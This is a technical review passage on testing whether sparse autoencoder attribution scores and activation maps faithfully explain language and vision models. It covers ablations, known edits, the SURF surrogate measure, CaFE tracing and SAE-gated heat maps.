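Rⱼ = wⱼ · (average aⱼ over the 2,000 test sentences − average aⱼ over 100 reference sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same data, so the difference between their averages is mostly chance. Suppose a component has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 2.1 on the test sentences. If the reference average is 2.0, the score is +0.05, but another 100 reference sentences might average 2.2 and make it −0.05. The probe weight doesn't depend on this draw, which probably explains why it did so much better on sign. The neural probe's scores use the same kind of reference and probably have the same problem. Averaging scores over images of one class, with zero as the baseline, avoids it.

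Scores for single sentences don't cancel in this way. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 components with the largest local SHAP scores and the 20 with the largest global ones, then zeroed each component in turn. The local scores matched the effects far better. But many of the globally important components were inactive in any given sentence, and zeroing an inactive component changes nothing. Local scores could therefore win just by reflecting which components were active. To control for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with active components only:

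| Probe and measure | All: local | All: global | Active only: local | Active only: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, size | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural, size | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Linear, sign | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural, sign | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The local scores lost their advantage on size but kept it on sign. Any similar test on a CLIP SAE needs the same control. The gap on sign is less impressive than it looks, because the local correlations are only 0.09 and 0.14 and most of the gap comes from the negative correlations of the global scores. The global scores are the same for every sentence, so one unlucky set of reference sentences could have made all of their correlations negative.

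Even a perfect local score could have the opposite sign from the ablation effect in this experiment. The scores compare a component's activation with its average, but the ablation set it to zero. If a component has a weight of 0.5, an average activation of 2 and an activation of 1 in a given sentence, its SHAP score is −0.5. Setting the activation to zero lowers the probe's output by 0.5, so the ablation effect is +0.5. The scores also apply only to the last token of the sentence, while the ablation changed every token.

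A larger mismatch is that the scores explain a probe, while the effects come from GPT-2 itself. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) zeroed single components in four combinations of language model and SAE, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient of the model's own output predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from a linear probe were correct in only 17–35%.

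The probe did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token. It predicts no change for components active only earlier in the text, and a prediction of zero can't have the right sign. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement in the film-review study comes from explaining the probe. It also supports using Act×Grad to predict sign when the gradient comes from the output of interest, as it does in the CLIP work.

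### Known changes to a text

On natural sentences, a low correlation could mean that the scores are poor or that the experiment can't detect good ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made pairs of sentences with a known difference. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word, and in another 100, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so it was a usable but imperfect measure.

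They then used AUROC to measure how well the scores identified the components whose activations had changed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed component ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. Local SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The probe weights had an AUROC of 0.610 for insertions and 0.503 for deletions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many components, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. The design may also favour insertions. The added clause always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the activations, whereas a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. If the scores come from the edited sentence, as the paper implies, the components for a deleted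 word may already be inactive when the method scores them. With photographs, it would be safer to score the version that still contains the muzzle.

The researchers also zeroed components in the edited sentences to see whether the scores matched the effects on the output. Local SHAP scores correlated with these effects at 0.536 after insertions and 0.254 after deletions. Both correlations were better than most of the results on natural sentences, which suggests that scores are easier to validate when the cause is clear and known.

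### Known changes to images

Dreyer and colleagues provide the best test of SAE components against a known effect in vision. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using image embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the most influential components for the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds, and contributed on average 4.9% and 2.8% of the output. If these attribution scores are right, making an image redder should push the classifier towards "not melanoma".

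The researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, capping it at the maximum. Accuracy on melanoma images fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell only from 74.3% to about 71.4%, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden most of the effect. One would expect these opposite changes if the classifier uses red as evidence against melanoma. General damage to the images explains them less well, though unusual images can also push a classifier towards one answer.

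Doubling the red in an image confirms the sign of the scores but not their size, because it is not the opposite of removing a component, and a change in accuracy can't be compared with a share of the output. The edit reddened the lesion as well as the background, and probably changed many other components. Doubling the blue instead would help show whether the effect is specific to red.

In a second experiment, Dreyer and colleagues changed the classifier. To find a "red" direction, they took the average difference between the embeddings of images where one of the two components was strongly active and those where it was weak. They then trained a new classifier on embeddings shifted by random amounts along this direction, which made red a less reliable cue. Reddening the images now lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the original classifier. Both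 components also scored as less relevant, and one now favoured melanoma.

This is stronger evidence than the first edit, because the classifier's dependence on red decreased while CLIP and the SAE stayed the same, and the scores decreased too. It is still an easy case for Act×Grad, because only normalisation and linear steps come after the SAE.

Other experiments compare scores with measured effects across many visual concepts, but do not use SAEs. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes removing concepts from images and measuring how far the class probability fell. Larger changes in a concept's importance went with larger falls in probability (rank correlation 0.656). Part of this correlation could come from poor edits, since an edit that damages the whole image might lower both the concept's importance and the class probability.

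In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) had more control because they trained the dependence into the model. They fine-tuned copies of OpenFlamingo-4B, a vision-language model, on artificial images of simple objects, and varied how often a feature such as a square shape went with a particular label. The resulting copies relied on the feature to different degrees. They then measured the effect of changing the feature and compared it with a score, the average gradient of the output along a direction that represents the feature.

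The correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. For the other two pairs, top or bottom and left or right position in the image, the scores had no significant positive correlation with the effects. The researchers had fitted the directions to labels from a CLIP model, so the problem could be the directions instead of the gradient. SAE components could be tested the same way, by training a model to use a cue, finding the components that respond to it, and checking whether their scores grow with the model's measured dependence on the cue.

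### Paired images and what components mean

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to create pairs of images that differ in one respect. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs of bird images in which one attribute changes, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. Their synCOCO dataset has 2,534 pairs of images in which one kind of object disappears from an everyday scene.

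Before using the pairs, the researchers match each attribute to a small group of components, usually at most three, whose activity best fits human annotations of ordinary photographs. They count a group as active if any of its components is active. The test score, TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in activity (from 0 to 1 or back) of the group for the attribute that the edit adds, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that it removes. Suppose the "spotted" group switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and the "plain" group switches off in 50, with no changes the other way. The score is 0.60 − (−0.50) = 1.10, out of a maximum of 2. For synCOCO, where edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

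TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs, unlike several established interpretability measures. It also showed that some matches with the annotations were only correlations. For TopK SAEs on bird images, the fit to the annotations improved with SAE size up to 2,048 components, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply.

These tests assess what components mean, not what they contribute to a prediction. TAPAScore is calculated only from whether components are active, without using any classifier's prediction. A "spotted" component could therefore respond perfectly to every edit and still have no effect on the predicted species.

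To test contributions with the pairs, a researcher could run a classifier on both images, copy the "spotted" component's activation from one to the other, and measure how much of the difference in output this reproduces. This would be activation patching with images instead of prompts. Attribution scores could then predict the effect of replacing the activation with a realistic value instead of zero.

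The edits are imperfect, so comparing the classifier's outputs on the two images would not be enough. Groups of components for attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues also estimate that up to about 10% of the synCUB pairs that passed their automatic check contain faulty edits. For synCOCO, people checked every pair and rejected 36% of those that had passed the automatic check.

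### Can the scores reproduce the output?

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests are too unreliable to measure faithfulness. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may change other concepts, and can create off-distribution vectors. They cite earlier work in which researchers hid which features a model used on ordinary inputs by altering its behaviour on unusual ones.

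Their alternative is to require that an explanation reproduce the model's output through a simple calculation, called a surrogate. For a class i, their measure, SURF, uses

ŷᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ aⱼ + constant

where αᵢⱼ is the importance that the explanation gives to component j for that class. SURF compares this with the model's real output in two ways. One is the average absolute error over all the logits. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities:

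D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

If the model gives 0.9 to "St Bernard" and 0.1 to "Newfoundland", and the surrogate gives 0.7 and 0.3, D is 0.2. D includes every class because a surrogate can pick the right top class while getting the other probabilities badly wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on three explanations of known quality. The best used the final layer's own weights, the second kept their directions but had random importances, and the worst was entirely random. SURF gave probability errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883, respectively. An older measure, which reconstructs the activation vector and runs the final layer on it, gave 0, 0 and 0.882. It missed the random importances because it doesn't use importances. The test shows that SURF can detect bad importances. However, its perfect result for the best explanation is guaranteed, because the surrogate has the same form as the final layer.

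Kumar and Ahuja compared seven methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. The SAE had the lowest probability error, at 0.195, compared with 0.878 for CRAFT. Its surrogate's top class matched the model's on 99.2% of images. On VGG11, an older network, the SAE's error rose to 0.567 and the agreement fell to 62.4%. Their conclusion that none of the methods is faithful seems too strong for the SAE on ResNet-50, because they set no threshold for an acceptable error and allowed only five active components at a time.

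SURF also doesn't separate error caused by wrong scores from error caused by missing components. If the final layer is linear and each importance is exact, αᵢⱼ = wᵢ·vⱼ, then the surrogate's error for class i is wᵢ·(b + ε), the contribution of the SAE's offset and reconstruction error. An SAE can therefore get a poor SURF result even when every component's score is right. The measure is still useful for measuring how much of the output the components account for, which a deletion ranking can't show.

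SURF also works only at the final linear layer. Zeroing a component there changes the logit by exactly that component's contribution, so the objection about off-distribution vectors matters least at this layer. Deletion is much riskier in the middle of a network, but components there don't affect the output linearly, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work.

A more basic limitation is that an explanation can reproduce the output without identifying what caused it. Suppose a muzzle component and a coat component always have the same activation, a, and the St Bernard logit is 2a. Three explanations could assign the muzzle and coat importances of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. All three reproduce the logit exactly on every photograph, but they imply that removing the muzzle component would lower it by 2a, a and 0 respectively.

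Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F(x) be the model's output and x₁ one of the observed activation vectors. Choose a direction ζ at right angles to every difference between observed vectors, and define

F*(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero for every observed vector, so F and F* give identical outputs on the data. But an edit that moves x partly along ζ can have any effect, depending on the length and sign of ζ. Activations and outputs alone therefore can't determine the effect of such an edit. Gradients or interventions can, because they show how the actual network responds in directions that the data doesn't cover. The proof doesn't rule out using SURF on gradient-based scores, but it means a low surrogate error can't replace measuring their effects.

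Experiments with known causes show the same problem. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses simulated data in which some concepts have no influence on the network's internal activity. Even when these concepts were unrelated to anything else, regression coefficients and a related statistic gave them three to seven times as much importance as the paper's own method did. In a medical example from Janizek and colleagues, a marker that usually appears on a hospital's X-rays of pneumonia patients will predict a model's diagnoses even if the model looks only at the lungs.

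In one test, researchers fine-tuned models on images where a feature usually went with one label, then examined them on images where it went with the opposite label. A score based on the model's gradients got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of the 60 models, while a score based only on correlations with the model's outputs got it right in 18%. For a second feature, whose relation to the label stayed the same, the gradient and correlation scores were right in 98% and 100% of the models, respectively. An audit using only images like those used in fine-tuning would therefore not have shown that the correlation score was unreliable.

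## Whether the highlighted image regions are the right ones

The tests so far check how components affect the output. But a list of components usually comes with pictures, each marking the part of the photograph where one component is most active. If the picture for the top component marks the St Bernard's muzzle, most people will conclude that the muzzle produced the score. For that to be true, the muzzle must also have activated the component. Exact ablation effects don't test this, because they only measure what changes when an already active component is ablated.

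### Where a component is active and what activates it

At the start of a vision transformer, each patch's vector describes only that patch. In every layer, attention then adds a weighted sum of information from all the patches to each patch's vector, using weights computed separately for each patch. The SAE receives only the resulting vectors, so it has no record of which patches the information came from.

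Suppose one patch shows spilled pills, and an attention layer turns information about pills into a new direction that represents despair. A patch of bare floor attends to the pills patch with a weight of 0.6, while the pills patch attends to itself with a weight of 0.1. If the pills patch supplies 5 units of the new direction, the floor patch receives 3 units and the pills patch receives 0.5. A component for this direction is then six times as active on the floor patch as on the pills patch, although the floor's pixels supplied none of it.

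The numbers are invented, but Han and colleagues found a CLIP component much like this one. They named it "Despair", and it was most active on a patch of background floor in a picture with spilled pills.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a family of such cases in DINO, which is trained without labels. DINO's "Elsewhere" concepts are active on the patches around an object but not on the object, and they vanish when the object is removed from the image. For many ImageNet classes, one of them is among the few most important concepts. An activation map for such a concept could mark the lawn around a St Bernard, and an auditor would suspect that the classifier relied on grass, even though the concept depends on the dog. This evidence is stronger than a comparison of two maps because it includes the effect of removing the object.

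It also shows that "the importance of a patch" can mean the importance of the patch's pixels or of the vector that the network holds at the patch's position in a later layer. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) study the second in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* and argue that existing methods often fail to isolate it. Highlighting an image region, however, normally implies that its pixels are important.

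### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), applies an ordinary attribution method to the component's activation instead of a class score. It starts from the patch where the component is most active and passes credit back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers to the image patches. The explanation consists of the patches that receive the most credit (the pills, for "Despair"), even if the component was most active elsewhere.

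Han and colleagues tested the method on CLIP ViT-L/14. For each layer, they trained a Matryoshka SAE on 500 million ImageNet patches. In this type of SAE, nested groups of components each have to reconstruct the vector without the rest. The researchers started with a blank image, restored patches from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded how quickly the component's activation returned. For comparison, they also restored patches in order of the component's activation on them.

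CaFE recovered the activation much faster across the layers. It had a modest advantage even for components that were active in the right place, so tracing can help choose better patches within a region as well as find a different region.

The researchers tried four attribution methods. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for attention, did best, followed closely by Integrated Gradients. The other two were plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from runs with random sets of patches hidden. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) found that gradients in transformers violate a form of completeness that convolutional networks satisfy naturally, which is a reason to distrust unmodified gradients here. They correct the violation by pruning and rescaling some of the backward paths.

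The test supports CaFE over activation maps, but activation maps are a weak baseline because they were never designed to find the input that caused an activation. The test also measures only sufficiency. Han and colleagues write in their abstract that CaFE's patches better recover "or suppress" activations, but the experiment they describe only inserts patches. Covering the pills in the complete photograph and checking whether the activation on the floor falls would test necessity. It would also avoid starting from an unfamiliar blank image.

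The same experiment could check their claim, based on the maps, that "Despair" requires both spilled pills and a frowning face. A map scores each patch separately, so it can't show whether both are needed or each just adds something. Another of their components seems to represent the number three. In different images, its map marked three round objects, two dogs and a person, and the digit 3 on a ball. If the component does respond to the number of objects, restoring two of the round objects should have little effect until the third appears. The insertion curve would then rise slowly even if the map were perfect.

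Most activation maps may still be roughly right. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 components in each layer by hand and marked those whose most active patches didn't match the traced region. They found few mismatches before layer 9, all of them components of the class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. The share of mismatches peaked at about 14% in layer 22, though with only 100 components the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 22%. The count measures how often the two kinds of map disagree, so treating it as an error rate for activation maps assumes that the traced regions are correct. Even if most activation maps are right, a reader can't tell from a single map whether it is misleading.

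Kim and colleagues, including the same researchers, published an extended version in 2026 with more careful wording. The C in CaFE now stands for "Concept-Anchored" instead of "Causal", and the maps show "attributional" evidence. They describe insertion as a proxy for sufficiency, and say that CaFE "generally" beats activation maps, instead of the earlier paper's "highly outperformed". The new wording fits the evidence better, because passing credit backwards is a calculation about the network, not an intervention on the image. The experiment is the same, so the extension doesn't make the original result any more certain.

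### Using an SAE to correct a heat map

An SAE can also help with an ordinary heat map, which shows the regions that matter to the whole prediction rather than to one component. Sula started from TransMM, a transformer method that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that weight. TransMM keeps the positive products and combines them across layers into one score per patch.

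Sula's correction gives each patch t a second score, from an SAE on the patch vectors:

sₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ (gₜ·vⱼ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the patch's vector xₜ, and aₜⱼ is the activation of component j there. Each term is the Act×Grad score of one component at one patch. The method then subtracts the median score of the image's patches and divides by a measure of their spread. From the result, ŝₜ, it computes a gate:

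wₜ = c^tanh(κŝₜ)

The gate multiplies the attention that TransMM assigns to the patch by a factor between 1/c and c. With c = 10 and κ = 0.5, it leaves attention unchanged for a patch with the median score, multiplies it by 2.9 for a patch one unit above the median, and divides it by 2.9 for a patch one unit below.

Sula tested the maps on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, applying the gates at three layers of each model. SaCo, one of the measures, removes groups of patches separately. Faithfulness Correlation works like C-μFidelity, replacing random sets of 20 patches with the image's average. Pixel Flipping is a deletion test on patches, so lower scores are better, and its scores can be compared only within a dataset.

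| Images | Map | SaCo | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With SAE gates | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | With shuffled directions | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With SAE gates | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | With shuffled directions | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
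| | With SAE gates | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled directions | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The SAE gates improved on TransMM in all nine results. SaCo rose by 10.5% to 34.8%, Faithfulness Correlation rose by 9.7% to 43.0%, and Pixel Flipping, where lower is better, fell by 1.8% to 10.8%. All the improvements were statistically significant except the one in Pixel Flipping on endoscopy images.

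Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Sula chose the layers, c and κ for each dataset by comparing results on these same three measures, using separate images, but did not tune TransMM. The results also depend on the choice of measure. In the follow-up workshop paper, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (Sula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat, 2026), widening the gates' range on ImageNet improved SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 but worsened Pixel Flipping from 8.139 to 8.515. Still, the improvements on test images are too consistent to dismiss.

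### What the SAE contributes to the gains

It is less clear that the improvement comes from the SAE. The gradient gₜ is the same for every component at a patch, so one can take it outside the sum:

sₜ = gₜ · Σⱼ aₜⱼvⱼ = gₜ · (xₜ − b − εₜ)

The score is the gradient times the SAE's reconstruction without the offset b, so it doesn't depend on how the reconstruction is split into individual components. The workshop paper's Direct baseline skips the SAE and multiplies the gradient by the patch's own vector, giving gₜ·xₜ. The two scores differ only by gₜ·(b + εₜ), which the paper treats as a single error term.

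For example, a patch might have a muzzle component with activation 3 and gradient 0.2, and a grass component with activation 9 and gradient −0.02. The patch's score is then 3 × 0.2 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.42. Another SAE might represent the same sum with one meaningless component that mixes muzzle and grass. The score would still be 0.42, and the heat map would be identical. Better heat maps are therefore no evidence that the SAE has found the right components or that their individual scores are correct.

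Sula's main argument that meaningful components matter is the shuffled control in the table, which keeps the activations but pairs each one with another component's direction. Adding up the wrong directions gives a different vector, so the thesis is mistaken in saying that the shuffle destroys the components' meaning while preserving the quality of the reconstruction. The control compares the gradient times roughly the right vector with the gradient times a wrong one. The Direct baseline, which has no components, would probably pass the same test.

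The two ablations in the thesis don't settle the matter either. The activation-only version usually improved SaCo by a few percent. The gradient-only version mostly did no better than TransMM, although it beat the full method on SaCo for endoscopy images. Its poor results are unsurprising, because it adds up the gradients of all 49,152 components, including the inactive ones. By the same algebra, this is the gradient times a fixed vector (the sum of every direction in the SAE) that has little to do with the patch.

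The thesis omits the most important comparison, which is with Direct. A lead over TransMM shows that multiplying gradients by activations adds something to attention, but only a lead over Direct could show that leaving out the offset and the error helps, perhaps because they contain noise. If Direct did equally well, nobody would need to train SAEs for this purpose.

The SAEs' accuracy gives a rough idea of how far apart the two scores can be. At the layers used for chest X-rays, the thesis's SAEs explained 91–94% of the variance, so the error was typically 25–30% as long as a vector's deviation from the average. An error of that size could make a real difference to the scores, and even a short error can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that the output depends on. The error is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The workshop paper describes the difference as coming from directions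 orthogonal to the learned components, but there is probably no direction orthogonal to all of them, because its SAEs have 49,152 directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

The SAE does add a breakdown of each patch's score, which Direct can't provide. In photographs of academic gowns, for instance, Sula found that a face component reduced the attention credited to the person wearing the gown. The breakdown can also reveal mistakes, such as a fur component reducing the credit given to a giant panda's fur, or a feather component doing the same to vultures' feathers. These are claims about single components, so they need the ablation tests described earlier, which measures of the finished heat map can't replace. The workshop paper names components by showing the patches where each is most active. It describes those patches as "triggering" the component, which is a risky inference given CaFE's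 results.

### Why two correct steps can give a wrong explanation

Suppose both steps have passed their tests, so the muzzle activates a component and the component raises the St Bernard score. The muzzle still might not raise the score.

Covering the region that supplies most of a component's activation may not change the score, because the output can depend on only part of that activation. Suppose a dog's-head component has an activation of 10, with 7 from the muzzle and 3 from the ears, and the score rises with the activation up to 3 and then stays flat. Setting the component to zero makes the score drop sharply, so the component matters. But covering the muzzle lowers the activation only to 3, and the score doesn't change.

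If a component is active on both the lawn and the dog, the class token may take information only from the dog's position. CaFE starts from the component's most active patch. If that patch is on the lawn, CaFE could correctly trace an activation that did not affect the output. It would be safer to start from the positions where the component's Act×Grad score is highest. These per-position scores are the separate terms in Sula's sum.

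The muzzle can also affect the output by other routes. It might activate a second component that favours "Newfoundland" and lowers the St Bernard score by as much as the first one raises it. For an SAE on CLIP's final class token, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in a pixel p as

∂y/∂p = Σⱼ (∂y/∂aⱼ)(∂aⱼ/∂p) + (the effect through ε)

A picture of one component and its region shows only one term of this sum, and the other terms can cancel it. The formula also applies only to small changes, and hiding a muzzle is a large change. FaCT can divide a component's contribution exactly among the pixels, but only because every step in its layers is a weighted sum.

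A researcher can test the whole chain by editing the region and then restoring the component. Suppose the original similarity to "St Bernard" is 0.30, and covering the muzzle lowers it to 0.18. With the muzzle still covered, the researcher sets the component back to its original activation, and the similarity rises to 0.27. Restoring this one component recovers 0.09 of the 0.12 drop, so most of the muzzle's effect depends on it. If covering the muzzle had changed nothing, or restoring the component had recovered nothing, the picture would have been misleading even though each step was correct.

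This kind of test matters even more for longer chains. Kim and colleagues draw graphs that connect concepts in six layers of ResNet-50 to the predicted class. For a tiger cat that the network misclassified as a boxer dog, the graph shows a route from the upper part of the photograph through several boxer-like concepts. Their insertion and deletion tests cover only two layers at a time, so good results support each step separately. To test the whole route, one could cover the upper part of the photograph and check whether the boxer concepts weaken and the prediction changes to "tiger cat".
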